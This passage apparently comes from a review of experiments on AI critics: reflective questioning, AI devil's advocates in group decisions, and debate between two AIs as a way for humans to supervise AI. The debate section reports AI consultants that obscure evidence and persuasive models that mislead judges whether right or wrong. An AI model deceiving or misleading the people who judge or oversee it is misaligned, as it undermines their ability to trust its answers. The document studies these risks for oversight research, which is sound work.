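The reflective AI had a significant effect only on the trolley dilemmas, where it narrowed the gap between people's approval of diverting the train and their approval of pushing someone. BIT suggests that the questions made people notice how similar the two cases are and answer more consistently. But many philosophers think there is a real moral difference between diverting a threat and using a person as a means to stop it, in which case answering more consistently could be a mistake.

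To test whether the effects lasted, BIT removed the AI and gave everyone two new problems: choosing a gym membership from a set that included a decoy, and deciding whether to see a badly reviewed film after paying for the ticket. Neither the decoy effect nor the sunk cost effect differed significantly between the groups. People who had read good advice about a hotel booking a few minutes earlier did not apply it to the film decision, and people who had answered reflective questions did no better.

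#### How dropout affects the results

Of the people who started the survey, 94% finished it in the group without AI, 83% in the group that could click for help, 70% in the group that saw advice by default and 65% in the group with the reflective AI. The AI, Pip, took up to ten seconds to reply, and the median completion time rose from about six minutes without AI to nearly ten with either default advice or reflective questions. The default-advice and reflective groups lost people at similar rates, so waiting and typing probably caused more people to quit than the reflective questions did.

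This weakens the comparison because random assignment makes groups alike only at the start. The people who completed ten minutes with the reflective AI may have been more patient, or keener on chatbots, than those who finished without AI. Half of them had used a language model before, compared with 42% of those who finished without AI. BIT found the groups acceptably balanced on the characteristics it had recorded, which did not include patience.

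BIT therefore calculated worst-case bounds. This method removes people from the group with less dropout until both groups have kept the same share, and assumes that everyone removed gave the same extreme answer. Matching the reflective group would require removing about 31% of the people who finished without AI. About 52% of all those who finished without AI kept the hotel after the large payment. If everyone removed had kept the hotel, 30% of the rest would have kept it. If everyone removed had chosen the library, 75% of the rest would have kept the hotel.

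Under assumptions like these, some of the results for every problem could shrink substantially or even reverse. The assumptions are extreme, since the participants who dropped out are unlikely to all agree about hotel rooms. The large effects of default advice on anchoring and outcome bias are probably real. The small differences for the reflective AI and its one significant result are much less certain.

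This trial also differs from the usual test of critique because it examined whether questions help people form a judgment rather than revise one. Participants didn't record an answer before they used Pip, so nobody can calculate how often the questions led them to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

### Making people question an AI's plan

Pip's reflective questions resemble cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people reason before they can go on. Doctors already use versions of it, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer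 first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the suggestion.

When the AI was wrong, 64% of people who were immediately shown its suggestion chose the same wrong ingredient, compared with 48% of those in the forcing groups. Only 8% of the people shown the suggestion immediately found the right ingredient, compared with 27% in the forcing groups and 49% of people with no AI. Over all the questions, however, the forcing groups did about the same as those shown the suggestion immediately, finding the right ingredient 57% of the time compared with 56%. This implies that the forcing groups did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. Ma and colleagues' devil's advocate involved the same tradeoff.

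Buçinca and colleagues also found that people least liked the designs that most reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who chose the best replacement from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effortful thinking. The increase among the rest, from 3% to 6%, could be due to chance.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of question that, unlike delays and extra clicks, tell people what to think about. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written material for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Each task came with a plan of the AI's steps and a draft based on it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered their group's questions, rated the work again and wrote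 feedback.

One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify the assumptions behind the AI's choice of that step. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Overreliance, meaning acceptance of a faulty plan, was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the "what if" group. The difference between those two was statistically significant, which supports asking about assumptions over asking "what if". But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the result doesn't establish that either exercise is better than none.

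In a second analysis, Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for participants' traits and differences between tasks, and the order of the groups reversed. Estimated accuracy was 33% in the assumptions group, 52% in the control group and 58% in the "what if" group. The order of the tasks also reversed, and people appeared to do better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones. One possible explanation is that the analysis swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Until someone resolves this, the advantage of the assumptions question is uncertain.

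The assumptions group might have caught more errors because its exercise supplied specific material about each plan, rather than because of the kind of thinking it called for. GPT-4o wrote possible assumptions for each step, and participants could choose from these or write their own. The "what if" questions came from a fixed template, so participants had to come up with the specifics themselves.

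Interviews with 12 other people suggest how this helped. One participant skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin checking it. The assumptions exercise led them back to a particular step, where the AI seemed to have used information that wasn't in the source document. Another participant complained that "what if" had "interrupted my thought process". Six of the 12 preferred the assumptions exercise and four preferred "what if".

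The larger group's opinions were different, and they were a poor guide to which exercise worked. Ghosh and colleagues report that users perceived "what if" as more helpful than the assumptions exercise, although the difference in ratings was not significant. Users rated doing both highest, but doing both did not significantly reduce overreliance.

Participants in this experiment reviewed the AI's plan. They had not spent weeks on it or told friends about it, so they had little reason to defend it, and their main risk was accepting it too easily. People reviewing their own plans may resist the same question, or answer it with the justification they already had in mind. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people might check an AI's work than of how they would respond to a challenge to their own.

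### When there is no right answer

Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, tested challenges to people's own work. They asked 45 design students to redesign a website where residents report potholes, graffiti and similar problems to their local government. Such a site has no single correct design, because residents, city staff and community groups want different things from it. The students worked for 20 to 30 minutes, went through a 15-minute review, and then revised their designs. They were split into three groups of 15, each with a different kind of review.

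One group of students only reflected on their work. Another read step-by-step written guidance on thinking through conflicts between the people a design affects. The third used an AI agent, running on GPT-4.1, with a deliberately adversarial tone. It produced four objections to the student's own design, each from the point of view of someone the design might affect. The student marked which objections were useful and could set some decisions off limits, and then the agent produced four more. The researchers adapted the written guidance from the agent's instructions, so comparing those two groups shows what the AI's specific objections added to the general method.

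| Average per student | Reflection | Written guidance | Opposing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

The agent and the written guidance both led to significantly more editing and reconsideration than reflection did, and the agent had no significant advantage over the guidance on either measure. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from a good list of things to think about, which doesn't require an AI.

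The agent's objections may still have made it easier for students to act. Students with written guidance added significantly fewer ideas than those who just reflected, and three of the 15 neither added nor revised any. One of the three said that working out the tensions would take a day or two. Another student found that asking whether people would approve of each new idea "brought all those ideas down". The agent's objections were narrower. For example, it pointed out to one student that older residents might not use smartphones or computers. The student had proposed a chatbot that would answer every question, and changed it to one that would pass people to the city's call centre. Five students in the agent group rewrote a total of six ideas, while the guidance group rewrote one and the reflection group rewrote none.

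The students marked about half of the objections useful and about a quarter not useful. Eleven of the 15 also moved some of their existing ideas into the area that was off limits to the agent. Several protected their plans to use a chatbot or other AI, reasoning that the benefits outweighed the risks or that they could solve the problems later. The protected area kept students in control of the process, but it also let them exempt their favourite ideas from criticism. One student felt that the agent had attacked everything, while others became more confident because their ideas had withstood its objections. Han and Martelaro warn that a design that survives made-up objections still needs to be shown to real residents.

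It is also unclear whether the designs improved. No outside judges scored them, and the students' own ratings of how well they had met the brief did not differ significantly between groups. More editing suggests engagement, but edits can make a design worse. With 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the agent and the written guidance.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, 130 people judged two trolley dilemmas on a six-point scale and then read a ChatGPT argument against whatever they had decided. About 32% switched sides on diverting the trolley, and 37% switched on pushing someone off the bridge. Those are high rates for life-and-death judgments, but the study had no comparison group that answered twice without reading an argument. Switching sides could also mean moving only one point, across the middle of the scale.

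People were more likely to change their first judgment if they had less confidence in it or had found it harder to make, while general trust in AI and previous experience with language models made no detectable difference. This is roughly how people should respond to a good argument if their confidence reflects how well they have thought the matter through. More worryingly, in the bridge dilemma, older adults with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to adopt the AI's position. They may have found the argument harder to evaluate and deferred to the AI. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, so the pattern needs replication.

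### What separates useful challenges from extra effort

The most helpful challenges in these experiments gave people something specific they didn't have. The default version of Pip supplied a figure for births and a reason to ignore the money already spent on a hotel. The opposing agent named a group of residents whom a student had forgotten. A list of candidate assumptions may also explain the difference between Ghosh and colleagues' two exercises. General questions took about as much time and left people to find the specifics themselves.

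The 1984 experiments are a counterexample, since a general instruction worked there. Those participants had the relevant evidence in front of them and needed to look at it from the other side. A question can prompt people to do that, but it can't supply a missing fact, such as how many babies are born in a day. This doesn't explain why reflective questions didn't help BIT's participants, who had all the facts they needed about the hotel and the library. Those questions may have been too open. "Would you still choose the hotel if you hadn't paid anything?" addresses the mistake directly, whereas "What feels like the most important part of this problem to you?" lets people answer "the $300".

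Specific objections are riskier than questions because they can be wrong. Pip's confident and inconsistent advice about magazines did more harm than any of its reflective questions. The news experiment suggests that the risk is greatest when a critic objects to everything. An honest critic that stayed quiet about most good answers would save people time and prevent mistakes, but none of these experiments tested one on people's own plans.

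Neither people's effort nor their sense of how useful the work was is a reliable sign that it helped. Buçinca and colleagues' participants disliked the designs that protected them from the AI's errors. Ghosh and colleagues' participants gave their highest ratings to a double exercise that had no clear benefit. Design students reconsidered as much with a page of instructions as with an adversarial agent, and nobody knows whether either group produced a better website.

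A more practical test is whether the challenge gives the person something to check. If a chatbot asks the bakery owner what she is assuming, she has to guess which of her many assumptions is the weak one. If it points out that she based her sales forecast on the new shop getting as many passers-by as the first, she can stand outside the new shop on a Saturday morning and count them.

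## Experiments on groups with an AI devil's advocate

In a group, someone who notices a flaw in a plan may keep quiet because everyone else seems to like it. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term groupthink for cases where the wish to agree suppresses criticism. Appointing a devil's advocate is an old remedy, and researchers studied it with people in the role for decades before anyone tried a language model.

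### Human devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Much of the early research compared three ways of running a meeting. In devil's advocacy, part of the group proposes a plan and the rest attack it without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, the rest build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. In consensus, everyone talks until they agree, and nobody is assigned to object. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared all three in 1986 and found that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations than consensus. But people in the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

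Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that decisions were better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk write that more than 20 years of research supports the same conclusion for both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. An unchallenged recommendation is a fairly weak baseline, though, because any discussion of the expert's plan might improve on it.

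Researchers have not settled whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better. The 1986 study found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the reverse in 25 groups, although the groups with a devil's advocate took longer to produce their plans. Conflict does not always make a meeting less pleasant. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers played a business game, and those who used dialectical inquiry were more satisfied than those who used either other method.

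In all these studies, someone objected because a researcher had asked them to. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as having a member who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant discussed a compensation case with what appeared to be several other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two of the others agreed with her that compensation should be low. Another member, person B, either agreed as well or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed that B meant it, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both cases. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

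In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of support for the view they already held. A follow-up experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who was known to believe the assigned position, one who was known not to, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. People who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and their solutions were rated higher, than people who faced any of the three. The most surprising result is that the sincere dissenter did better even than the devil's advocate who was known to believe the assigned position. Once someone has been given the role of objector, believing what they say doesn't seem to be enough.

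Some of this difference may be reasonable, because a sincere objection is itself a little evidence, unlike an assigned one. But Nemeth and colleagues measured how much people thought and how good their ideas were, not whether their decisions were more often correct.

In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that dissent helps in two ways. A sincere opponent stimulates people's own thinking, which she says role-play doesn't do because you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A single challenger also frees other people to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong, because a majority gets its power from being unanimous. An AI critic might free people to disagree without stimulating their thinking, since it would only need to break the unanimity.

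### The case for giving the job to an AI

People who play devil's advocate may worry about being accepted by the group, and they may argue half-heartedly for a position they don't hold. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a language model so that no member has to take the role. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a chatbot that lets a member send it an objection privately and then posts a reworded version as its own, so that nobody can punish the member for objecting.

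One problem with an AI devil's advocate is that group members know it doesn't mean what it says. A model instructed to oppose the majority would have argued the other side if the majority had voted differently, although Chiang and colleagues write of language models presenting "genuine opposing viewpoints". If Nemeth's findings carry over, group members will respond by rehearsing the case for what they already think. An AI's objection is also easier to ignore than a person's, because most people would feel rude ignoring a colleague but have no such reason to answer a chatbot. The AI has no standing in the group, so it can dissent without being penalized socially, but the group may also not listen to it.

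None of the experiments below compared an assigned AI critic with one that people believed was sincere, so they test this disagreement only indirectly.

### Four critics of a flawed risk model

Chiang and colleagues ran the first of these experiments. They had already found that groups follow AI recommendations, including wrong ones, more than individuals do, and wanted to test whether a second AI could make groups more careful.

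The participants worked online in groups of three and predicted whether real criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each of eight defendants, the members read a short profile with age, gender, race, criminal history and latest charge, then made a prediction alone. They then saw a prediction from a risk model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and voted again. The majority vote was the group's decision.

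The researchers had deliberately made RiskComp unreliable by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten prior adult offences from its training data. In the pool of test cases, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others, or about 56% overall. Participants could not easily notice this, because they had practised on eight cases in which RiskComp was right 75% of the time and which included no defendants of the kind missing from its training data.

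Some groups held their discussion without an AI critic, and the rest had one of four critics built on GPT-3.5. Two critics argued against RiskComp's prediction and two against the majority's first vote. In each pair, one critic only posted three short questions at the start of the discussion. The other was interactive and replied with a sentence or two challenging the reasoning whenever a member posted an analysis that agreed with the prediction or vote it opposed.

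The task was finished by 350 people in 120 groups. Only the interactive critic of RiskComp significantly raised accuracy compared with having no critic (β = 0.135, p = 0.047). This effect is in standard deviations, because the researchers compared each group's result on a case with other groups' results on the same case. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome can't be more than about 0.5, so the gain was probably no more than seven percentage points, or roughly one extra correct decision in every 16.

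None of the critics significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong recommendations. The improvement came mostly from cases like those in RiskComp's training data, with no reliable improvement for the defendants whom RiskComp handled worst. Chiang and colleagues point out that the critic had access to RiskComp's predictions but not to information about what its training data had left out. In one group, a critic posted the question "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" This was the right question to raise, but nobody in the group had the information to answer it.

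The critic that asked three questions about RiskComp and then stopped may even have made groups more willing to follow RiskComp when it was right (p = 0.062). If the effect is real, it resembles what Nemeth found with human devil's advocates. People who hear a recommendation attacked may look for reasons to support it.

#### How many chances the study had to find something

The one significant accuracy result is weaker than its p-value suggests. The researchers compared four critics with the control group on three outcomes: accuracy, reliance on right recommendations and reliance on wrong ones. That makes 12 comparisons. If no critic had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of finding at least one result with p below 0.05 would be:

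1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Chiang and colleagues then repeated the analysis separately for the familiar and unfamiliar kinds of defendant, which brings the total to 36 comparisons and the chance of at least one false positive to 84%. These figures are rough, because the comparisons share a control group and much of the same data. Still, a simple correction for 12 comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.004, and 0.047 is far above that. They report no such correction. The interactive critic may well have helped, but someone would need to test it again, on its own, before relying on it.

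Dropout adds to the uncertainty. The number of groups that finished ranged from 17 with the interactive critic of the majority to 28 with each critic of RiskComp. The researchers did not collect data on why people left. Neither critic of the majority had a significant effect, but 17 groups is too few to rule out an effect.

#### Better decisions and lower ratings

The groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest. Their average rating was 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in the groups whose critic asked RiskComp-related questions only at the start. They also rated the information from their teammates as less useful than groups without a critic did (3.82 compared with 4.41). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable, and these groups did write about 200 more words than groups without a critic.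 But people who felt less successful may also have had a more realistic view of the task, since predicting whether a stranger will commit a crime is very hard.

In the chat logs, one interactive critic corrected a group that had misread a 21-year-old defendant as a juvenile. Others repeated themselves or asked about facts that weren't in the profile, and people began to make fun of them. "Let the devil dance by its own," wrote one participant. Another, discussing a defendant with 19 prior crimes, told the critic that there was "no time to rethink". Models newer than GPT-3.5 are much better at following a conversation and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But any model assigned to object would still have to do so when the evidence gave it little basis.

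### An AI that objects when a group agrees too quickly

Nobody in Chiang and colleagues' groups knew whether a defendant had reoffended, which limited how much discussion could help. In other decisions, the group has all the facts it needs, but they are divided among its members. Psychologists study such decisions with hidden-profile tasks, in which the best option is clear only if members combine what they know. Groups often fail at these tasks because they spend their time discussing facts that everyone already has.

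In a large experiment of this kind, described in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) put 414 people into 138 groups of three and asked each group to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten criteria, such as publications and teaching, and the correct choice was the one rated exceptional on the most criteria. Everyone could see the ratings on four of the criteria, and each member also had a private sheet with the ratings on two more. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each person could see.

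| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second member | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third member | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The whole group, if everyone shares | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three members starts out with a different favourite, for sensible reasons. On the four public criteria, A and B have one exceptional rating each and C has two, so a group that discusses only what everyone knows will lean towards C. If the second and third members share everything but the first says nothing, the totals are two for A and three each for B and C, which makes A look like the worst candidate although A is the best.

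#### How the facilitator decided when to speak

A third of the groups had no help. In another third, an AI facilitator posted in the group chat, and in the rest, each member had their own AI facilitator whose messages only they could see. The facilitators could summarise the discussion, nudge someone who had contributed little, or play devil's advocate.

The system checked for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 scored each of the three actions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be. It scored playing devil's advocate higher if members were agreeing quickly without objections or alternatives, and lower if they were already disagreeing, if they had only just started, or if the facilitator had recently raised an objection. When the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. If someone posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message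 and started again to avoid sending an outdated reply.

For a devil's advocate message, GPT-5 had instructions to state the current consensus, name a rival candidate and give strong reasons for choosing the rival. This is closer to dialectical inquiry than to pure devil's advocacy, because the group gets an alternative to consider as well as an attack on its favourite. GPT-5 was also instructed not to reveal what type of message it was sending, so participants could have taken an objection for the AI's real opinion, whereas Chiang and colleagues' participants knew that they were talking to a devil's advocate.

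However, the facilitator was not an honest critic, because it objected when agreement came early, whether or not the group was right. It saw the candidates' ratings only if someone typed them into the chat, so it otherwise had no basis for identifying A as the right choice. Objecting to early agreement is still better than objecting to everything if groups that agree within a few messages are wrong more often than groups that have compared the candidates properly.

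In the shared version, the facilitator's instructions listed which member held information on which criteria, an advantage it would lack in most real meetings. The instructions showed that the first member was the person to ask about teaching, for example, but not that this member's sheet rated A as exceptional in it.

#### What happened to the groups' decisions

A group succeeded if all three members voted for A. Without help, 15 of 46 groups did so (32.6%), compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with the private facilitator and the same number with the shared one. This is a much larger gain than in the reoffending study, and it is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.022 for each version, and 0.009 for the two together). The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with each version as without help, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 6.28.

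The shared facilitator seems to have brought out more information. Groups that used it mentioned 2.3 private facts about candidate A on average, compared with 1.7 in groups without help. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which was not a significant increase, but they spent less of their discussion repeating public facts.

Both versions also made groups much more likely to agree. Members posted nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement with a choice, and the odds of a unanimous vote, for any candidate, were more than four times as high as without help. This complicates the result, because a group counted as a failure if two members picked A and one picked B. A facilitator that only persuaded members to agree with each other would turn some of those groups into successes.

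Córdova and colleagues calculated how many members of each group could see, by the end of the discussion, that A had more exceptional ratings than either rival. These figures help distinguish the effect of better information from that of easier agreement. The table combines their categories into two.

| Members who could see that A was best | No AI | Private facilitator | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
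| None or one | 6 of 28 groups succeeded (21%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Two or three | 9 of 18 groups succeeded (50%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

Groups with a facilitator did better in both rows. The benefit is clear in the second row, where half of the unaided groups failed to agree on the right answer even though most of their members could see it. The first row is harder to interpret. When at most one member could see that A was best, a unanimous vote for A means that at least two people accepted a choice that their own information didn't clearly support. They may have sensibly trusted a colleague who made a good case, or they may just have wanted to agree, in which case they could as easily have agreed on B. A wish to agree can't explain the whole effect, though, because if every group deferred to one member picked at random, only a third would choose A.

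#### What the devil's advocate contributed

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from devil's advocacy. Nearly every participant received a summary. Devil's advocate messages reached 56% of people with a private facilitator and 76% of those with a shared one, and nudges reached 22% and 59%, respectively. A running tally of each candidate's exceptional ratings nearly solves this task, so the summaries may account for most of the gain.

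To measure the effect of the objections, researchers would need to randomly assign some groups to a facilitator with the devil's advocate switched off. Comparing groups that received an objection with those that didn't would not be enough, because the system sent objections to groups that were agreeing quickly, and such groups probably differ from the rest in other ways. They may have contained a persuasive member, or people who wanted to finish and collect their payment. The objections may have been essential, added nothing, or slowed down groups that had already found the right answer.

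There are other reasons to be careful. Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 groups under rules set in advance, mostly because a member never cast a final vote. The groups were strangers who met once by text, and the task has a correct answer that someone can find by counting. In an earlier experiment they discuss, an AI facilitator increased information sharing but did not reliably improve accuracy.

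### When one member has less power

Members of those groups had equal standing, so the main risk was that they wouldn't think to share what they knew. In a workplace, a junior employee may know what she wants to say but decide that saying it isn't worth the trouble. Two papers from a team in South Korea test whether an AI critic helps in that situation.

The first study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), involved 48 people in 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose an employee to promote and a company to hire as a contractor. The researchers gave the seniors information that favoured a safe choice and gave the junior information that favoured a bold one. They also told everyone that the seniors would decide afterwards whether the junior deserved a bonus. Each group did one task without AI and the other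 with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument to the majority view after about every eight messages.

Both juniors and seniors were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome when the AI took part. Juniors' satisfaction with the process, for example, rose from 3.92 to 4.68 on a seven-point scale. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without being punished, did not change significantly. One junior said in an interview, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." This fits Nemeth's point that a single challenger makes it easier for others to dissent, and suggests that the challenger doesn't have to be human.

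*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the private channel proposed in *Amplifying Minority Voices* with 96 people in 24 groups. In half of the groups, the AI posted only its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior member could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own views. The AI mixed these with its own counterarguments so that the senior members couldn't tell where any message came from. Only the junior member knew the channel existed.

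The channel made juniors feel less safe, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The table shows the juniors' average scores. Every group also did one task without AI, so the first column covers all 24 juniors and the other two cover 12 each.

| Average among juniors | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Private channel added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
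| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the discussion (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors with the private channel typed more, but the increase wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also felt less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied. The interviews suggest that this was because seniors ignored the AI's messages. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," said one. A junior lost nothing when the seniors ignored an argument that the AI had come up with, but if she had written it, she saw her own opinion dismissed and couldn't defend it without revealing that it was hers. One junior had expected the idea to get more recognition if the AI presented it, but ended up "a little intimidated".

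The channel was also awkward to use. Juniors had to follow the discussion, decide what to say openly and what to send privately, and then wait up to eight messages for the AI to post it. A faster version that let them approve the wording might have been less frustrating, but it would not have made the seniors pay more attention.

The two papers are probably not independent evidence in favour of AI counterarguments. Both report the same average for the juniors' psychological safety with counterarguments, 4.08, and the same standard deviation, 2.15, so the 2026 paper seems to include the 12 groups from 2025 and add 12 new ones with the private channel. If so, the first column of the table combines two sets of juniors whose scores without AI differed. Those in the 2025 groups had an average safety score of 3.67, so the new juniors would have averaged about 4.83. Safety would then have risen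 slightly with counterarguments, from 3.67 to 4.08, and fallen steeply with the private channel, from 4.83 to 3.17.

All of these papers' findings about people with little power come from 24 Korean adults, 12 for each version of the AI, who played a role for an hour or two. The researchers note that people in Korea may defer to seniority more than people elsewhere. The fall in safety is probably too large to be due to chance, but the experiments don't show whether it would happen to a real employee with a real manager. An employee who could lose her job for disagreeing openly might rather have her objections ignored than be identified as the person who raised them.

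The experiment also can't show whether the groups made better choices, since neither task had a correct answer. Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. One junior saw little reason to involve the AI if the outcome would be the same, and several seniors admitted they paid it less attention as the discussion went on. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring groups to reply to each counterargument, or rate their confidence again, before they vote. That would make the AI harder to ignore, but a group that has to answer every objection will soon tire of the bad ones, as the people who ignored GPT-3.5 did.

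## Experiments in which people judge a debate between two AIs

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person, often with less knowledge of the subject than the AIs, judges which answer is correct. Each AI can reply to the other's objections, whereas in the experiments described so far, anyone who thought an AI's objection was wrong had to work out the reply alone.

Researchers developed debate to help people supervise AI, not to help them make decisions. Companies train AI systems partly on human ratings of their answers, and those ratings become unreliable when people can't tell which answers are right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI point out flaws in the first one's answers, so that the ratings would reward true answers. Later experiments also show how people respond to an argument with and without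 a rebuttal.

### How debate and consultancy work

In its simplest form, a debate goes like this:

1. Both AIs see a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
5. One AI wins and the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

Suppose two AIs debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first AI points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second AI replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither fact, and each AI raised the one that helped its own case.

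The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true of human judges, but they describe idealised cases in which it is true. An AI might claim to have counted the prime numbers below one million. The judge can't check the total, but can check whether any single number is prime. The AI has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is also wrong, and the opponent points to a wrong one. The AI then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks it.

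Arguments about masks or business plans are harder to divide into clear parts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a problem that Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. A debater on the wrong side could make a long, complicated argument that the debater on the right side had no short, simple way to rebut.

To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used consultancy as its baseline and assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. When the judge already favours the other answer, the consultant is in effect a devil's advocate.

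### Early results and hidden information

The first tests with human judges were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes later results as mixed. The results seem to depend a lot on whether the debaters can see information that the judge can't.

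Michael and colleagues hid a short story from the judge. The debaters, most of them students from a university debate team, had read it and could show the judge short quotations that the software certified as genuine, up to about 1.8% of an average story in each round. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. The researchers added the consultancy condition months after the debates began, so they did not collect the two sets of results at the same time.

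Judges made mistakes for different reasons in debates and consultancies. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater might have caught. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled consultant would be better at this. When GPT-4 did the arguing, there was no difference between debate and consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not yet have been good enough at deceiving judges or exposing deception.

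Later work with stronger models fits this explanation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), the text was also hidden from the judges, and human accuracy reached 88%. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, because judges agreed with the consultants more often whether the consultants were right or wrong. Jones and colleagues found that the truth had less of an advantage when a chatbot argued than when a person did, and they suggest that this advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. If so, one-sided argument will become riskier as models improve.

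In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. This makes sense, because debate can then only help the judge interpret what she already has. A judge who can't see the story also learns a fact from every verified quotation, and two debaters arguing opposite sides will together find most of the passages that matter. Someone planning a second bakery is between these cases, because she knows more about her shop than any chatbot does but perhaps less about leases or employment law.

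### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate about COVID-19, a subject people already had opinions about, unlike the plot of a story they hadn't read. They surveyed 650 people in the US and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

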